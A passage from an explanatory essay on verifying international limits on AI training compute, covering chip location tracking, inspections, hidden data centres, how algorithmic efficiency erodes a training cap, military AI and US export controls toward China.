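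On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its location tool, which covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. So tracking works for customers who cooperate, but the announcement doesn't show how well it would work against a government trying to defeat it.

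Eastland reports that the act, still before Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It would not allow anyone to switch off a chip found in the wrong place. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, under which an advanced chip would have to confirm that it had a valid licence before connecting.

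### Finding out what a chip has done

Training records kept on chips work only if both governments trust the chips. China would have to rely on firmware from Nvidia, and the United States on firmware from Huawei. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording what passes through the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. Inspectors could compare the recordings with what the operator says its chips did. The method can't detect undeclared chips, and the recordings would need further analysis to show whether a training run broke the rules.

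Inspectors can already visit declared data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. The most demanding audits, with surprise visits, destructive testing of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

If inspectors can't establish what a group of chips is doing, they can still check that it is switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat shutdown as the last resort in declared data centres. Checking for it would reveal few secrets, because inspectors would only have to confirm that no power was reaching the chips. But billions of dollars of the owner's equipment would sit idle, so few companies would accept a treaty that often relied on shutdowns.

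### Data centres that nobody declared

In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed the country's secret weapons programme. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that the proposals also focus more on declared facilities than on hidden ones.

A building with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts of power and usually has large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A building with 1,000 H100s has cooling that resembles a hospital's or supermarket's. With 100, everything fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

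That test is weak evidence for an exact limit. Intelligence agencies can also use informants, sales records and electricity data, but the test data centres weren't deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might be able to hide 10,000 H100s or even 100,000, though the larger number would be difficult.

Chip records give a rough idea of how many chips could be hidden. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to control, because a secret factory for advanced chips would be much larger than a secret data centre and very hard to equip.

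### How a cap wears away

A cap on training compute limits the total number of operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a cap of 10^26 would allow a run about five times as large.

Better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, which is close to a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a cap of 10^26 operations would permit after two years what once took 9 × 10^26. To keep the same models out of reach, governments would have to cut the cap to a ninth. The last column of this table assumes that the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed.

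| Years after the cap begins | What 10^26 operations can do, in operations at the start | Cap that would keep the same models out of reach | H100s needed to reach that cap in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 |

After little more than a year, a forbidden training run would fit in a data centre too small for satellites to identify reliably. A violator willing to let the run take a year could use a data centre that small from the start, since 8,000 H100s can do 10^26 operations in that time. With newer chips, even fewer would be needed.

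A cap might slow progress in algorithms, because researchers often need large experiments to find out which ideas work. Governments could also try to restrict research on efficiency, but that would mean controlling software and ideas, which are very hard to monitor.

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared specify a cap on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The strictest, from Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have banned DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. It would also monitor groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary AI servers. Such a low limit leaves more room for algorithms to improve, but inspectors would have to deal with universities and small companies as well as a few giant ones. Scher and colleagues add a separate limit on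 further training of existing models, which developers could otherwise use to get around the cap. A cap on training doesn't prevent developers from getting better results on hard problems by running a model for longer.

### Why a cap misses most military AI

One H100 running for a week does about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, enough to train a small model that recognises vehicles from a drone. A cap of 10^26 operations is about 400,000 times that amount, and even the monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose would start at 10^22, about 40 times that amount. A training cap would therefore miss the small models and chips that steer drones in Ukraine, as export controls on data-centre chips do. It would also have almost no effect on the targeting software used in Gaza.

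An inspector also can't tell from a chip whether a model is for military use. States may want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology, a general difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception*. In 1922, by contrast, governments lost nothing their economies needed when they agreed to build fewer battleships.

Shavit's training records would help a little, because they could show whether the training data included code for cyberattacks. But an army could take a permitted model and adapt it on a few servers. Over several years, a cap might still slow improvements in the models that armed forces can adapt. It would have its greatest effect on a sudden bid for superintelligence, the danger that Hendrycks and colleagues worry about most, provided that such a bid still needed an enormous data centre.

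### Calls to pace development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Neither promise limits how much compute the companies may use. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and President Trump rejected a slowdown.

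One objection to a slowdown is that China would catch up. That depends on whether China would slow down too, and it would matter less if the American lead were as large as Trump says. Another is that the leading companies would benefit from rules that held back their competitors. This is a good reason not to let them write the rules by themselves, but the danger could still be real. American competition law might also prevent companies from agreeing to slow down without the government's approval.

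Evaluators who work inside a company could learn things that can't be detected from the chips, such as the purpose of a training run or a new algorithm that makes a cap obsolete. But China has little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies. Shavit described the underlying problem in 2023, when he wrote that rivals who would all prefer to test their models more carefully may have no way to check whether the others are doing so.

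### Do export controls help?

Avellar and Grunewald argue that the United States can use export controls to test methods that an international agreement would need later. Smugglers would try to evade the location checks and inspections, so officials would learn which methods work. The controls also give the government a reason to pay for these methods before any treaty exists.

But a country is more likely to accept monitoring if it gets something in return, and China gets nothing from American export controls. In July 2025, after members of Congress had proposed tracking chips, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied having any. In DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the Information Technology Industry Council, an American lobby group for technology companies, objects that the latest version of the act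 raises the possibility of reporting what customers do with their chips. It says this would add to foreign distrust of American technology. The council has an interest in making this argument because its members would lose sales, but the Chinese regulators' reaction suggests that the concern is real.

Export controls could also make chips harder to count. A Chinese company with smuggled chips has a strong reason not to declare them, so a treaty might have to offer an amnesty. Tracking new chips is practical mainly because so few companies can make them. If the controls push China to build its own supply chain, inspectors will eventually need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's.

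Shavit suggested using export controls as part of a bargain. If the United States and China could agree on permitted uses for advanced chips and verify compliance, the United States might be able to lift some restrictions. China would gain something from inspections, and the United States would learn more about how Chinese companies use their chips. The United States would also have to let Chinese or neutral inspectors into American data centres, and its export controls do nothing to prepare it for that.
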